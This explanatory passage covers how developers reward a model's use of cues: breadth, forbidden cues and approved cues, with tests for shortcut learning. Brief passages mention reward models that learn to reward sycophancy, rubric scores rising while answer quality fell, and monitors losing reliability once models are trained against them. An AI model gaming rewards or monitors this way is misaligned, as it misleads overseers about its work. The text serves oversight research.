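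Besides reading the predicted marks, Talukdar and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to the classifier's output. These estimates also matched people's marks better after training. But they set out to measure plausibility, and such estimates can be wrong. A more direct check is to change a cue and see whether the answer changes. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applications. Seeing that an application mentions the applicant's gender doesn't show whether the score depends on it, and testing that requires changing only the gender.

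### Arguments for and against breadth

The main argument for rewarding broad cue use is that it limits the loss of accuracy when a cue fails. A narrow model might be right 96% of the time in normal conditions and 50% of the time when its main cue fails, while a broader model might be right 94% and 85% of the time. The broader model is then more accurate overall if the main cue fails in more than about 5.4% of cases. If errors made after a failure are also more harmful, for example because they all affect the same group of patients, the broader model is preferable at a lower rate of failure.

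However, a developer rarely knows that rate. A backup cue can also hide a problem. If a hospital's new scanner removes the cue that a model mainly uses, the backup may keep accuracy high enough that nobody notices until the backup fails too. Someone should therefore monitor each cue separately, as well as the final answers.

Predictability is a better argument for rewarding the use of approved cues than for rewarding breadth in general. Using more cues can make a model harder to predict, since an overseer has to know how the model weighs them when they conflict.

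The strongest argument against a list of approved cues is that people don't know every useful cue. On the 16 tasks described earlier, models limited to hand-picked causal cues did worse than models given all the cues, even in new domains.

People also use cues they wouldn't defend. Fel and colleagues note that people tend to prefer sycophantic replies, so a reward model that copied people's choices perfectly would reward sycophancy. An overseer therefore has to decide which human cues to approve.

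These decisions take work, although Ghitu and colleagues found that their method could be effective with only 20% of the training pictures marked. Someone still has to notice the shortcut, and a cue such as sycophancy may not be visible in any single example.

Any measure of cue use can also become less useful once it is a target, as happened when the rubric scores rose while answer quality fell. Monitors can become less reliable after developers train a model against them. An overseer therefore needs some tests that are not used in training.

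### When each reward is defensible

Rewarding correct answers under varied conditions is the best default when an overseer can vary the conditions that matter and tell which answers are right. It leaves a model free to use cues people don't know about and doesn't require anyone to look inside the model. It is much weaker when people can't check the answers, which is also when they are most likely to depend on a reward model.

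Forbidding a specific cue makes sense when people object to the cue itself, as they might to gender in hiring, or have good reason to expect it to fail. The developer needs examples in which the cue varies independently of the answer, and should check whether the model has replaced it with another shortcut. If the cue is merely unfamiliar, forbidding it may only make the model less accurate.

Requiring a model to use approved cues is easiest to defend when training data are scarce and experts agree on what counts as evidence, or when someone has to check individual decisions. The cues must be enough to do the task well. The developer also has to test whether the model uses them, since a good explanation of its decision doesn't prove that it does.

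Oversight can reasonably reward a model for staying accurate when any one cue is removed, provided that several cues indicate the same answer and tend to fail separately, as a camera and a touch sensor might. Tests should also remove groups of cues that could fail together, such as the water and the reeds in a duck classifier's images.
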